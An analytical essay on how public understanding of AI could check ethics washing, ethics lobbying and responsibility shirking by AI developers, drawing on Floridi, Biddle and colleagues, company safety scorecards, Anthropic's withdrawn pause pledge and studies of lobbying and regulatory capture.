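# Public understanding of AI as a check on ethics washing, lobbying and responsibility shirking by developers

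## The three practices and the idea that public understanding can check them

Ethics washing, ethics lobbying and responsibility shirking are practices by which companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) can escape obligations that their products create. Ethics washing is making a company look more responsible than it is. Ethics lobbying is using talk of ethics, or promises of self-regulation, to hold off binding law. Responsibility shirking is doing less than the company's duty, or moving the blame for harm onto someone or something else. Several writers on AI ethics have proposed education as a remedy because they think companies would find these practices harder to get away with if more people understood AI and how companies talk about it.

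A company that sells software for screening job applicants could do all three. It engages in ethics washing when it publishes fairness principles and appoints an advisory board but gives the board no power to delay a release. It engages in lobbying when a legislature drafts a bill that would let outsiders audit such software for bias, and the company tells legislators that the bill can wait because its principles already address the problem. Later the software rejects qualified applicants because of where they live. The developer says that employers chose the settings, while the deployer, here an employer using the software, says that it relied on the software. The applicants find nobody to answer for the decision, and at least one of the two firms is shirking responsibility.

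### Floridi's definitions and remedies

Much of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who in 2019 described five ways organisations can go wrong between adopting ethical principles and acting on them. By his count, more than 70 sets of recommendations on AI ethics had appeared in the previous two years. His list includes the three practices above, along with ethics shopping, in which an organisation picks principles that fit what it already does, and ethics dumping, in which it does research abroad that would be unacceptable at home and then imports the results.

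Floridi calls ethics washing "ethics bluewashing", by analogy with greenwashing, the practice of seeming kinder to the environment than one is. An organisation bluewashes when it makes unsubstantiated or misleading claims about the ethical value of its digital products, or takes superficial measures in favour of that value, "in order to appear more digitally ethical than one is". Because the definition includes superficial measures, an organisation can bluewash even when everything it says is true. For example, its advisory board might meet and publish its minutes but have little influence on its decisions. Floridi thinks bluewashing is tempting because it can draw attention away from what is going wrong, hide conduct that ought to change, save money and win goodwill all at once. Google's external advisory council on AI, which the company announced in the spring of 2019 and closed within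 two weeks, drew accusations of ethics washing. Floridi disclosed that he was a member.

He recommends transparency and education to counter bluewashing. Companies should publish evidence for their ethical claims, and the intended audience should learn which effective practices a company really follows. This education consists of facts about companies, whereas a typical course on AI teaches how a model learns from data. He says members of executive boards and advisory councils need it as well as the general public. In the longer run, he hopes for measures of trustworthiness and a certification scheme, which would spare users from having to judge every claim themselves.

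Floridi defines ethics lobbying as "exploiting digital ethics to delay, revise, replace, or avoid good and necessary legislation", or the enforcement of such legislation. Because the legislation must be good and necessary, a company that opposes a badly drafted bill is not guilty of ethics lobbying. Nobody can therefore identify the practice without first judging the bill, and the two sides often dispute its merits. Floridi still values self-regulation where no law exists yet, where a law needs interpretation, and where ethics demands more than the law does. He also considers the argument that ethics lobbying is a poor strategy because legislation catches up sooner or later. He replies that even if it does, the delay can do much damage, and the mere suspicion of lobbying discredits honest self-regulation too.

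His remedy here is good law, effective enforcement, and exposure of the practice wherever it occurs. He gives public opinion a supporting role, because he thinks lawmakers resist lobbying more easily when the public can put the right amount of ethical pressure on the process. He suggests that exposure might be more credible if the digital industry made it part of its own code of conduct. This is an odd proposal, since the industry would be relying on self-regulation to stop its abuse.

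Floridi borrowed the term "ethics shirking" from finance. It means doing less "ethical work" (fulfilling duties, respecting rights, honouring commitments) in a given context the less return one mistakenly expects from it. In his account, shirkers typically behave worse where people are disadvantaged or institutions are weak, and the gig economy may be an example within rich countries. He attributes shirking to an unclear allocation of responsibility. Organisations shirk more when they think they can shift their responsibilities elsewhere, which is easiest to believe when their own part in the outcome is distant, diminished, delegated or distributed. The remedy is to reassign blame, praise and legal liability to those responsible.

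Education is Floridi's main remedy only for ethics washing. For lobbying he turns first to legislation, and for shirking to a clear assignment of responsibility. Yet he ends by saying that "the solution is often more and better information for all". He makes the Socratic argument that people often do wrong because they misjudge what will serve them, so organisations that come to see how shortcuts lead to worse problems later will take fewer of them. But he expects the malpractices to shrink only insofar as they rest on misunderstanding. A company that knows what it is doing has nothing to learn from such information, which can then work only indirectly, through the company's audience.

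### Shirking in the wider sense, and AI washing

Floridi uses "shirking" narrowly, to mean making less effort where it seems to bring little benefit. In everyday speech, shirking responsibility also means pushing it onto somebody else. Tech Policy Press' *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability* uses the word in a sense closer to this one. It accuses large technology companies of shirking, giving OpenAI as an example, and objects to treating structural harms as matters of personal responsibility. It draws a parallel with critics who called the climate activist Greta Thunberg a hypocrite for using plastic bottles.

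Developers and deployers can also blame an AI system for a bad outcome when people attribute agency to it, which Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025) describe as "moral outsourcing" in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*. In their description, technical advances are seen as inevitable progress, while the harms are seen as neutral by-products of a complex system.

"Responsibility shirking" covers both the narrow and the wide sense, because a firm that can pass on the blame has less reason to do the work. Others besides developers also shirk responsibility. Edward Harcourt, who directs the Institute for Ethics in AI at Oxford, warns in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing* (2026) that criticism of AI can itself become a way of hiding our own responsibility for the values these systems embody. He also remarks that most people now know the term "ethics-washing", but he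 cites no survey, and people can know the term without being able to recognise the practice.

Ethics washing is different from AI washing, which means misstating how much AI a product or firm uses. A start-up is AI washing if it tells investors that an AI system answers customers' questions when its staff type the answers, even if it makes no ethical claims. A developer whose products do rely on AI can still engage in ethics washing by misleading people about how carefully it tests them. To catch the start-up, an investor needs to find out what its software does, whereas catching the developer requires comparing its promises with its behaviour.

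### AI literacy, individual and systemic

Long and Magerko (2020), in *What is AI Literacy?*, described what people would have to understand about AI, and later authors often cite their definition of AI literacy. They reviewed 150 documents to find out what experts think non-technical learners should know about AI and what misconceptions those learners have. They defined AI literacy as a set of competencies that enables individuals to "critically evaluate AI technologies", to communicate and collaborate effectively with AI, and to use it as a tool online, at home and at work. They thought most people would not need to know how to program AI.

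Long and Magerko arrange the competencies under five questions: what AI is, what it can do, how it works, how people should use it and how people perceive it. None of the five is about the companies that build AI. The first competency, telling products that use AI from products that do not, would help against AI washing but hardly at all against ethics washing. They do note, however, that widespread misconceptions about AI can lead to misdirected regulation.

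The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, has its own definition of AI literacy. Point 56 of the European Commission's *Article 3* page defines it as the "skills, knowledge and understanding" that allow providers (roughly, developers), deployers and affected persons to deploy AI systems in an informed way and to become aware of AI's opportunities, its risks and the harm it can cause. Affected persons, such as the job applicants above, do not usually deploy anything, so for them the definition amounts to awareness. The Act's preamble goes further. The passage in Holistic AI's *Recital 20*, a compliance firm's copy of the official text, gives "to enable democratic control" as one purpose of AI literacy and correct enforcement of the Act as another. Since the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the binding duty requires providers and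 deployers only to support the literacy of their staff.

Democratic control of AI takes more than skilled use and awareness of risk. It also takes participation in governance, which *AI Literacy* (Lund and Teel, 2026) includes in its definition alongside using AI in context and questioning it critically. The paper distinguishes "consumers" of AI, who judge its outputs well but accept the system as given, from "agents", who can also question the assumptions behind the system and help to govern it. Technical skill does not decide which one a person is, since an expert who treats AI purely as a productivity tool is still a consumer. Someone with modest skills is already acting as an agent when they ask whose knowledge a system favours.

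AI literacy, then, is the knowledge and skills people need to use AI systems, judge them, and take part in decisions about them. Not everyone would accept so broad a definition. *Comprehensive AI Literacy* (Tadimalla, Cary and colleagues, 2025) calls the definitions contested, and *Artificial Intelligence Literacy and Sustainable Development* (Islam, Morshed and Islam, 2026) reserves "literacy" for the foundations and treats critical evaluation and governance as advanced competence. The disagreement is partly about words, but it matters in practice because a government could meet a target for literacy in the narrow sense without teaching anyone to judge a company's promises.

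A broad definition also raises a difficulty, because hardly anyone has the time to learn how models work, how companies test them, what the law requires and who lobbies whom. Systemic AI literacy addresses this by spreading literacy across a society's public and its institutions (legislatures, courts, regulators, newsrooms, public buyers), so that no one person needs all of it. In the division of labour that Islam and colleagues describe, citizens need "know-what", a basic awareness of what AI is and where they meet it; professionals need the "know-how" to implement and evaluate systems; and policymakers and regulators need the "know-why" to anticipate risks and design rules. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (2026) likewise calls for literacy among policymakers and members of the press as well as users. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) adds that literacy depends on the institutional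 conditions under which people can learn about AI, get access to it and come to trust it.

A British survey shows how an institution can matter more than the individual citizen. The government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation asked people to choose the greatest risks of AI from a list. The Joseph Rowntree Foundation's *We must act on AI literacy to protect public power* reports that 45% chose the loss of jobs, 35% the loss of human creativity and problem-solving skills, and 34% the loss of human control over AI. The list omitted environmental damage, so respondents could not register that worry and officials could not learn of it from the results. Even the best-informed respondent could not have fixed this omission, which was up to whoever wrote the questionnaire. The foundation also links some of the available answers, including the emphasis on existential risk, to marketing and lobbying.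 That claim is more open to dispute, because researchers with no commercial interest in AI share the concern about existential risk.

### The claim as a chain

The idea that public understanding can check the three practices is really a claim about a sequence of events:

1. A developer engages in washing, lobbying or shirking.
2. Someone recognises it.
3. Others learn of it.
4. Someone with power over the developer acts.
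5. The developer changes its conduct.

In the hiring example, a reporter might notice that the advisory board has never held up a release. Her readers learn of it, and so does the purchasing office of a city that is about to buy the software. The office makes an outside audit a condition of the contract, and the company lets the auditors in because it wants the sale.

Literacy serves a different purpose at each step. Recognition takes discernment, the ability to tell hollow claims from sound ones, which a person who distrusts every claim equally lacks. Tadimalla and colleagues worry about "uninformed AI opponents", who reflexively reject every use of the technology, as well as about uninformed champions. Sweeping suspicion also appears in scholarship. *AI Literacy for the Common Good* suggests that the whole objective of "responsible AI" may have been a marketing ploy and a case of ethics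 washing. That may be true in places, but an audience that takes it for granted gives a careful company no credit for its care, which removes one reason to be careful. Claims by companies that present themselves as safety-minded also need checking like anyone else's, and some may turn out to be true.

The news will spread only if the reporter's readers can follow the story and see why a board without powers is a problem. The next step is accountability, a relation in which an actor must explain its conduct to others who can judge it and impose consequences. Readers can judge a developer's conduct, but most have little power to impose consequences. The purchasing office can do both if someone there knows what an audit should contain. In the last step, a developer under pressure can improve its practices or its publicity, and only better practices would count as success.

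Because the steps depend on one another, strong evidence for one is not enough to establish the claim. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four steps after the initial misconduct succeeded 80% of the time when the previous step had. The developer would then change its conduct in about 41% of cases (0.8⁴).

Public understanding can also work without every step of the chain taking place. A company that expects informed observers to catch it may decide against ethics washing in the first place, and Floridi has something like this in mind when he writes that education makes companies less likely to try. Such cases are hard to count because nothing visible happens. The opposite problem arises when a regulator acts on an employee's tip and the developer reforms before the public hears about it. Steps two and three then take place among a few people inside an institution, and any literacy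 that helped was theirs rather than the public's.

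## Ethics washing: how it works and which signs reveal it

Ethics washing works because outsiders can seldom see how a company builds and tests its products. A developer that looks responsible attracts customers and skilled applicants more easily, and legislators feel less need to act. Careful conduct would earn this reputation, but it can mean delaying a release, paying for an outside audit or turning away a profitable customer. A set of principles, an ethics board or a pledge costs much less and looks much the same to outsiders. A developer is ethics washing when it adopts such measures without the careful conduct they imply.

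A signal helps people tell careful companies from careless ones only if careless companies would find it harder to send. Any company can write principles in an afternoon, so publishing them doesn't show that it is careful. An audit by people who are free to publish their findings is a more useful signal, because a careless company has reason to fear the result.

Companies can buy some signals of ethical commitment. In *Big Tech's Capitalization of AI Ethics*, Parviainen gives the example of the 2023 ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, an academic meeting that a company could sponsor for $75,000. In return, the company got a mention in the opening and closing remarks and its logo at the venue. Parviainen describes a "virtue economy" in which technology companies buy ethics and university labs supply it. The researchers may well stay independent and criticise their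 sponsors, but a logo doesn't show how a sponsor treats the people its products affect.

### When washing pays

A small model, for illustration only, sets out what a company has to weigh. Let B be the gain from being believed, c the cost of the signal, p the chance that someone exposes the gap between signal and conduct, and S the penalty that follows exposure, such as lost customers, departing staff or a fine. If an exposed company also loses the whole of B, washing pays while

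(1 − p)B − pS − c > 0.

With B = 10, c = 1 and S = 20, the left side is 9 − 30p, so washing is worthwhile only if p is below 0.3. In general, p must be below (B − c)/(B + S).

Public understanding could push p above the limit, because exposure becomes more likely when more reporters, buyers and employees know what to look for. It could also lower the limit. If audiences gave less credit for principles alone and B fell to 5, washing would be worthwhile only while p was below 0.16. If they instead demanded evidence that is expensive to produce and c rose to 4, the limit would be 0.2. Public understanding has less effect on S, because courts and regulators decide much of it, although customers and employees who leave add to it.

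The model also shows why distrusting every company works less well than telling careful companies from those that wash. Suppose a careful company earns the same B of 10 and its good conduct costs 6, which leaves it a gain of 4. Then the public comes to distrust all companies equally, and B falls to 5. The careful company now loses 1, while a company that washes and faces a 10% chance of exposure still gains 1.5. Blanket distrust therefore makes good conduct unprofitable before it makes washing unprofitable. A public that could tell the two companies apart would have kept rewarding the careful one.

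These numbers are invented, and p would be very hard to measure for a real company because undetected washing leaves no record. The model also assumes that companies calculate whether ethics washing is worthwhile, but many people who write ethical principles mean them. Intent matters less to an outsider than it might seem, because they can find a gap between a company's signals and its conduct even if nobody intended it.

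### When an ethics office has power

Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade (2025), in *How Can We Know if You are Serious?*, build their account on that gap. They found that some academic papers define ethics washing by a company's intentions, such as polishing its image or forestalling regulation, and others by its behaviour. They choose behaviour because outsiders can observe it. They define ethics washing as signalling a commitment to ethics without acting sufficiently in line with it. Floridi's definition, by contrast, includes the motive of wanting to appear better than one is.

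A company that behaves badly but never advertises its ethics may deserve blame, but it is not ethics washing. Biddle and colleagues leave open how closely a company's conduct must match its claims. They suggest that both the size of the gap and the harm it could do should count. For example, a company that overstates how strictly it tests for bias may help to put an innocent person in prison.

Biddle and colleagues concentrate on ethics offices, by which they mean any part of an organisation that is supposed to bring the other parts, including research and development, into line with ethical values. A symbolic office advertises this work without achieving it. Its members may be sincere and thoughtful and write good recommendations, but they lack power. Biddle and colleagues explain this with a 1971 theory by the organisation theorist David Hickson and colleagues, which holds that a department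 has power when other departments depend on what it does. For that, it must cope with uncertainty, be hard to replace and be central.

At the company from the previous section that sells software for screening job applicants, nobody knows for certain how the product will treat applicants from poor districts or how regulators will react to it. An ethics office copes with this uncertainty if it influences decisions about design and release. It is hard to replace if its staff get along with engineers and understand ethics and the technology well enough to see which technical choices could hurt someone. It is central if its work connects with that of many other departments and the company's main business would quickly suffer without it.

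Biddle and colleagues hold that an office with all three features has some degree of power, and that an ethics office is more than symbolic if and only if it has power. They concede that an office without power might still do some good, for instance if a poster about social responsibility makes an engineer think twice. They also accept that power does not rule out ethics washing. An office may have authority but far too few people for the size of the company. It may enforce the rules until a deadline approaches and then let a product out unreviewed. In the worst case, managers co-opt the office, and it insists on informed consent in research while helping to cover up misconduct elsewhere.

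Google's short-lived external advisory council is an example of an ethics body that lacked power. Google had said that the council would consider difficult matters such as facial recognition, but its members were unpaid outsiders who were to meet four times a year and make recommendations that the development teams could ignore. Biddle and colleagues argue that even if the council had lasted for years, closing it would hardly have disturbed Google's work. Other technology firms have created ethics offices, advertised them and shut them down with no apparent disruption, which Biddle and colleagues count as evidence of the same weakness.

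Interviews from the same period suggest that many ethics staff were in this position. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, studied technology workers whose job was to bring AI ethics into product development. They struggled to get attention in companies organised around launching software. They found ethics hard to express in the metrics that companies use to set goals, and frequent reorganisations cut them off from colleagues they relied on. Raising a problem was a personal risk, especially for people from marginalised backgrounds. The paper came out before the first AI companies published the safety frameworks discussed below, so it describes past conditions rather than those at any company today.

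An ethics office gains power when the company comes to need it. Biddle and colleagues see three sources of that need: pressure from the public and the market, pressure from governments, and demands from people the company needs to keep, such as major investors or engineers with scarce skills. They are not optimistic about any of the three, because campaign groups run short of money, consumers lack accurate information, politicians may depend on technology firms for campaign funds, and well-meaning executives have financial interests of their own. But outsiders who investigate an ethics office add to the pressure and may help turn a symbolic office into a real one.

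### Questions an outsider can ask

Biddle and colleagues supply more than twenty questions for journalists, auditors, regulators and others who want to investigate a company. Most of them come down to six, which work for pledges as well as for offices:

1. Is the promise specific enough for someone to catch the company breaking it?
2. Who can stop or change a product on ethical grounds, and who can overrule them?
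3. Has anyone used that power, and did the rest of the company comply?
4. What would the company lose by closing the office or dropping the promise?
5. Are the staff, the budget and the access to information in proportion to the company's work?
6. Who outside the company checks, and may employees speak freely about what they see?

Suppose a reporter asks the maker of the hiring software whether anyone has used their power to stop a product. If the company replies only that it takes fairness very seriously, the answer is hollow. A good answer would include a release that the board held up, the fault it found and what the engineers changed. The reporter can tell the difference without knowing how a model learns from data. Biddle and colleagues wrote for people who are neither AI experts nor company insiders.

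Often the company will not answer at all. Biddle and colleagues argue that this silence is itself evidence, because a company that advertises its ethics is obliged to answer critical questions about them in good faith. They call the inference defeasible, meaning that further facts could overturn it. A small firm may have nobody to answer questionnaires, and a company may withhold a full account of its security because it would help thieves. Silence about whether an ethics board has ever rejected a project is harder to excuse.

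### Scoring companies against their promises

In 2023 the White House secured eight voluntary commitments on safety, security and trust from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined them in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) breaks these commitments down into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the original wording. The researchers searched what each company had published before the end of 2024 for evidence that it had done what it said. Two of them independently scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 76% and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

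On average, companies met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple came last with 13%. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero on protecting model weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to run a copy of the model. The companies had also committed to supporting initiatives that help citizens understand the technology's nature, capabilities, limitations and impact, but Wang and colleagues found no company that had shown it did so.

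These scores measure documentation as much as conduct. Only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting, so a company could keep its word in private and still score zero. Other scores are too high. Companies did best on watermarking and tracing AI-made audio and images, where they averaged 92%, partly because companies that make no audio or image models passed automatically. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step here because the commitment was too vague to support a stricter test. In the model, vague wording lowers p and has no downside for the company.

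Exposure also depends on how much companies disclose, and lately they have disclosed less. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers out of 100 on what they reveal about the data, computing power, testing and use of their main models. The average was 41, down from 58 in 2024. Part of the fall is due to changes in the indicators and the addition of new companies, but some companies did withdraw information. For example, AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025, although its overall score was among the highest.

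IBM scored 95, which makes it hard to argue that a developer cannot be open and stay competitive. The three most transparent companies all sell mainly to businesses. One possible reason is that business customers ask questions and can switch suppliers, though the scores alone are not enough to establish this. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a low ranking but have little incentive to earn a high one. The signalling model would predict the same, since a company that cares only about its reputation discloses no more than its reputation requires.

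The most recent scores come from the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute collected evidence on 37 indicators for nine companies up to 3 June 2026, and seven outside experts graded them. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D−, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company got more than a D+ for existential safety, which concerns plans for keeping very advanced systems under control.

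The reviewers' comments largely explain who can stop a product and who can overrule that decision. At OpenAI, leadership can override the Safety Advisory Group. At Google DeepMind, it remains unclear which internal body could halt a deployment without the executives. Meta's framework gives the board no power over deployment, and xAI's has no defined decision-maker. Anthropic has an officer for its safety policy, but one reviewer found no independent audit of its safety evaluations. Reviewers also found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba on letting employees speak freely did not match their whistleblowing policies. The gap was widest at Meta, which had enforced a non-disparagement agreement.

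The grades can miss ethics washing because the institute cannot verify what companies tell it and has to assume that official reports are truthful. A successful lie would therefore raise a company's grade. Companies also earn credit for a few signals that take little effort, such as answering the institute's survey and endorsing a public statement on superintelligence.

Because the three sets of scores measure different things, the same company can look good in one and mediocre in another:

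| Company | White House commitments met, end of 2024 | AI Safety Index, summer 2026 | Transparency Index, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | C | middle group (average 36) |
| Anthropic | 80% | C+ | middle group (average 36) |
| Google | 77% | C (Google DeepMind) | middle group (average 36) |
| Meta | 67% | D+ | middle group (average 36) |
| IBM | 53% | not graded | 95 |
| xAI | did not sign | F | 14 |
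| Mistral | did not sign | F | bottom group (average 15) |

OpenAI could truthfully advertise that it ranked first among sixteen companies in keeping its commitments to the White House. Readers will be less impressed if they know that the researchers based the ranking on a count of published documents.

Word counts are even weaker evidence of conduct. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) analysed 424 articles from OpenAI's website and 30 research publications, dating from December 2015 to July 2025. Only 16 of the web articles, or 3.8%, used "ethics" or a related word. In 2024 the articles contained 7 mentions of ethics, 386 of risk and 687 of safety. The article with the most mentions of ethics announced a new compliance officer, and used the word because it was in his old job title at Uber. OpenAI tagged 52 research articles "Ethics & Safety", and 7 of them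 used the word "ethics" in the text.

The counts reported by Wilfley and colleagues do not support their conclusion that they have identified significant ethics washing. Ethics washing requires both a signal and conduct that falls short of it, and the study measures only the signal. If anything, a company that rarely mentions ethics is sending less of that particular signal. The figures do suggest that OpenAI came to present responsibility as a technical matter of safety and risk, which leaves less room for questions of justice. To find out whether OpenAI's conduct matches its talk of safety, someone would have to compare that talk with the tests it ran and the releases it delayed.

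### Pledges that companies weakened

Ethics washing shows most clearly when a company's new promises are compared with its old ones. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to certain danger limits. OpenAI's updated framework lets it adjust its requirements in response to what competitors do. Google DeepMind has in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and Meta has backed away from its own. All four companies also reversed their bans on military uses of their models between 2024 and 2026. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have built a durable replacement.

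In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing AI development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. All three make this conditional on well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on verifiable terms. They have not defined what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would judge, so nobody could currently show that they had broken these pledges.

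Anthropic's old pledge to pause training is a good example to test with the six questions, because the company and its critics have documented it well. In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied each level of dangerous capability in its models to a set of required safeguards. The policy "implicitly" required the company to pause training if its models outgrew its ability to follow the safety procedures, according to wording quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 24 February 2026, no longer contains the pledge.

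Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for restructuring the policy: its tests could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, which weakened the case for asking others to act; the political climate had turned against regulation; and a single company might find the strictest safeguards impossible to put in place. Williams and Freund report a further argument in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI: if Anthropic stopped while others carried on, it would fall behind and lose its ability to do safety research, and less careful developers might take the lead. In a statement quoted by Firstpost, the company blamed "heightened competition" as well as the lack of effective regulation.

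The promise was partly specific. Anthropic had defined the safeguards for the models of the time in detail but deliberately left those for much more capable models largely undefined. The thresholds also turned out to be unclear. On biological weapons, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either. Because the company itself was unsure whether its models had crossed a threshold, an outsider would have had little chance of proving a breach.

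Anthropic could overrule the promise under a clause in a footnote. Williams and Freund trace the clause's history. The first version allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". The second, from October 2024, made the pledge depend on what competitors did, because it allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection.

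Yet the policy did change the company's behavior. Anthropic says it built increasingly accurate filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons in order to meet the policy's third level of safeguards, which it activated in May 2025. Biddle and colleagues look for this kind of effect in an office with power. The company kept these protections when it dropped the pause pledge.

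Anthropic lost some trust when it dropped the pledge. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many close observers believe the company broke its commitments, and that some now regard safety commitments from any AI company as worthless. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on the online forum LessWrong, includes an admission that people could easily get the impression of a binding promise to pause, and that Anthropic is responsible for this. A commenter there recalls hearing from employees more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company's future decisions.

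Outside checks on Anthropic remain limited. Each year a third party reviews whether the company has followed its main procedures. Anthropic has also begun publishing regular reports on the risks of its models, including some models it uses only internally. But it writes these reports itself, and according to Williams and Freund, an independent reviewer must examine one only if the model is extremely capable and the company has redacted a significant part of the text. The sources do not show whether staff and budget were proportionate to the task.

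The policy had a traceable effect on the company's products, so as a whole it was not symbolic. But employees presented the pause pledge as binding when the company had left itself a way out, and the stakes were extremely high. On the definition by Biddle and colleagues, the pledge signaled much more commitment than the company had made. Williams and Freund, who disliked the change at first, came to think that honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company would not keep. They also point out that if no company can stop alone, Anthropic should be pressing harder for regulation than it has. Readers of the 2024 policy could have found the pledge's weakness in the footnote, without any technical knowledge.

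### Objections to the accusation

Someone who accuses a company of ethics washing looks discerning, seldom has to produce much evidence and loses little if the charge is false. In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020), the legal scholar Elettra Bietti agrees that companies use ethics as a cover. But she thinks critics have responded with "ethics bashing", which trivialises ethics itself by treating moral philosophy as a public relations technique, a rival to political action or an idle pastime for academics. In her view, moral philosophy is a form of inquiry that people need to judge which technology policies are better. Anyone who calls a company's conduct wrong is relying on ethics of some kind.

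The model gives a rough estimate of the harm from false accusations. The careful company above gained 4, which is 10 from its reputation minus 6 for its good conduct. If a false accusation damages it as much as a true one damages a company that washes, its gain falls to 4 − 30q, where q is the chance of such an accusation, and disappears once q passes about 0.13. A public that accuses carelessly therefore discourages the conduct it wants. This is a good reason to insist on the six questions before accusing a company of ethics washing, and to say openly when the answers favour the company.

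Other critics of the charge point out that imperfect self-regulation can still do good. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own, and Williams and Freund count eleven companies that followed. Williams and Freund also say that these frameworks formed a foundation for laws in California and New York and for the European Union's AI Act. If so, a voluntary policy with a loophole helped to produce binding rules. Public scoring has also led companies to disclose more. When Wan and colleagues' predecessors asked developers for transparency reports in 2024, the companies disclosed new information on an average of about 17 indicators each.

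But companies can copy bad practices as well as good ones. One of the institute's reviewers judged that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks in general, and Williams and Freund worry that others will copy the weaker commitments without the new risk reports. Self-regulation seems to do the most good when it produces something a company cannot easily take back, such as a law, a published method or a working safeguard, rather than a promise that lasts only as long as competitors behave.

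Harcourt worries instead about the people who make the accusation. He coined "us-washing" for criticism of AI that we use to whitewash ourselves. He compares it to scapegoating, in which a community loads its faults onto an animal, drives it out and feels clean. His example is a notice he once saw taped to the back of a cash register at a railway station, telling staff to smile when they gave change. He argues that a society that turned smiles into a tool of customer satisfaction should not be surprised when it builds chatbots that "commiserate" with the bereaved. He also refuses to excuse consumers by blaming greedy producers, because people wanted others to serve their wishes before chatbots existed.

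Harcourt is right that complaining about companies can be a comfortable way to avoid looking at ourselves, but it does not follow that a company is any less responsible for a false claim about its own testing. Customers who enjoy a flattering chatbot did not make that claim and cannot see the records that would disprove it. Harcourt's argument applies better to B, the model's term for what a company gains from being believed, because that gain depends on people who are willing to believe the company. People who would rather not know how an AI product affects others have a strong reason to accept a reassuring label, and teaching them to see through it will do little good until they want to know.

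## Lobbying and election spending: how AI companies shape law and how much the public can see

A reputation for responsibility helps a company most when a legislature is deciding whether to regulate it. The company can also try to influence the decision by sending lobbyists, paying for research and spending money on elections. Nearly all of this is lawful, and some of it leaves legislators better informed. The public can object to the rest only if it knows about it, and some of these activities are much easier for outsiders to see than others.

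### Ordinary lobbying, ethics lobbying and capture

Suppose a lobbyist for the maker of the hiring software tells legislators that employers, not the developer, hold the records an auditor would need under the audit bill. This is ordinary lobbying, and if the claim is correct, it will improve the bill. It would be ethics lobbying to tell them that necessary audits can wait because the company has fairness principles.

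The same witness can inform Congress and promote a company's interests. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts in early 2024. A former congressional staffer told them about a hearing to which a cryptocurrency exchange sent former senior officials who had worked on cybercrime. The officials gave Congress helpful information mixed with points that suited the exchange. The researchers did not approach anyone who then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI.

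Wei and colleagues define regulatory capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. Unlike ethics lobbying, which is a company's conduct, capture is an outcome in law or policy. Dishonest lobbying that fails is not capture, and neither is a bad law that industry did not influence. As with Floridi's "good and necessary legislation", somebody has to decide what the public interest is. The interviewees named 14 goals for AI regulation, and only preventing harm came up in most of the interviews.

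Most of the interviewees did not think industry had captured US policy on AI, though many worried about its influence. The majority feared weak rules or none. An older theory of capture predicts the opposite, that established firms will ask for strict rules, such as licences, to keep newcomers out. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) revives this worry for AI, arguing that lawmakers who know they lack expertise turn to the dominant technology companies, which have their own interests. Only three interviewees discussed companies using AI policy against competitors. One thought this was not yet a goal because developers still had to commercialise their products. That reason no longer holds, since the American AI market brought in about $41 billion in 2025, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). A company that asks for regulation therefore deserves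 the same scrutiny as one that opposes it, and so does a company that accuses its rivals of capture, because the accusation can also be a form of lobbying.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues urge policymakers and the public to treat regulatory capture as an emergency. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The companies' most common justification was that regulation stifles innovation. However, the researchers chose the articles to describe how capture works, and they say they did not measure its extent. Their count includes reports of lobbying campaigns whether or not the campaigns changed any law.

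### From public statements to private meetings

Public statements are the easiest channel to observe, since companies want people to read them. They can also set the agenda by influencing what policymakers discuss and in what terms. Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, more than any other mechanism. Some interviewees counted self-regulation as agenda-setting. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the White House commitments gave legislators an example of what AI rules might look like. Wei and colleagues add that this is not always harmful, and Anthropic's policy helped prepare the ground for binding laws. Self-regulation becomes ethics lobbying only when a company offers it in place of a necessary law.

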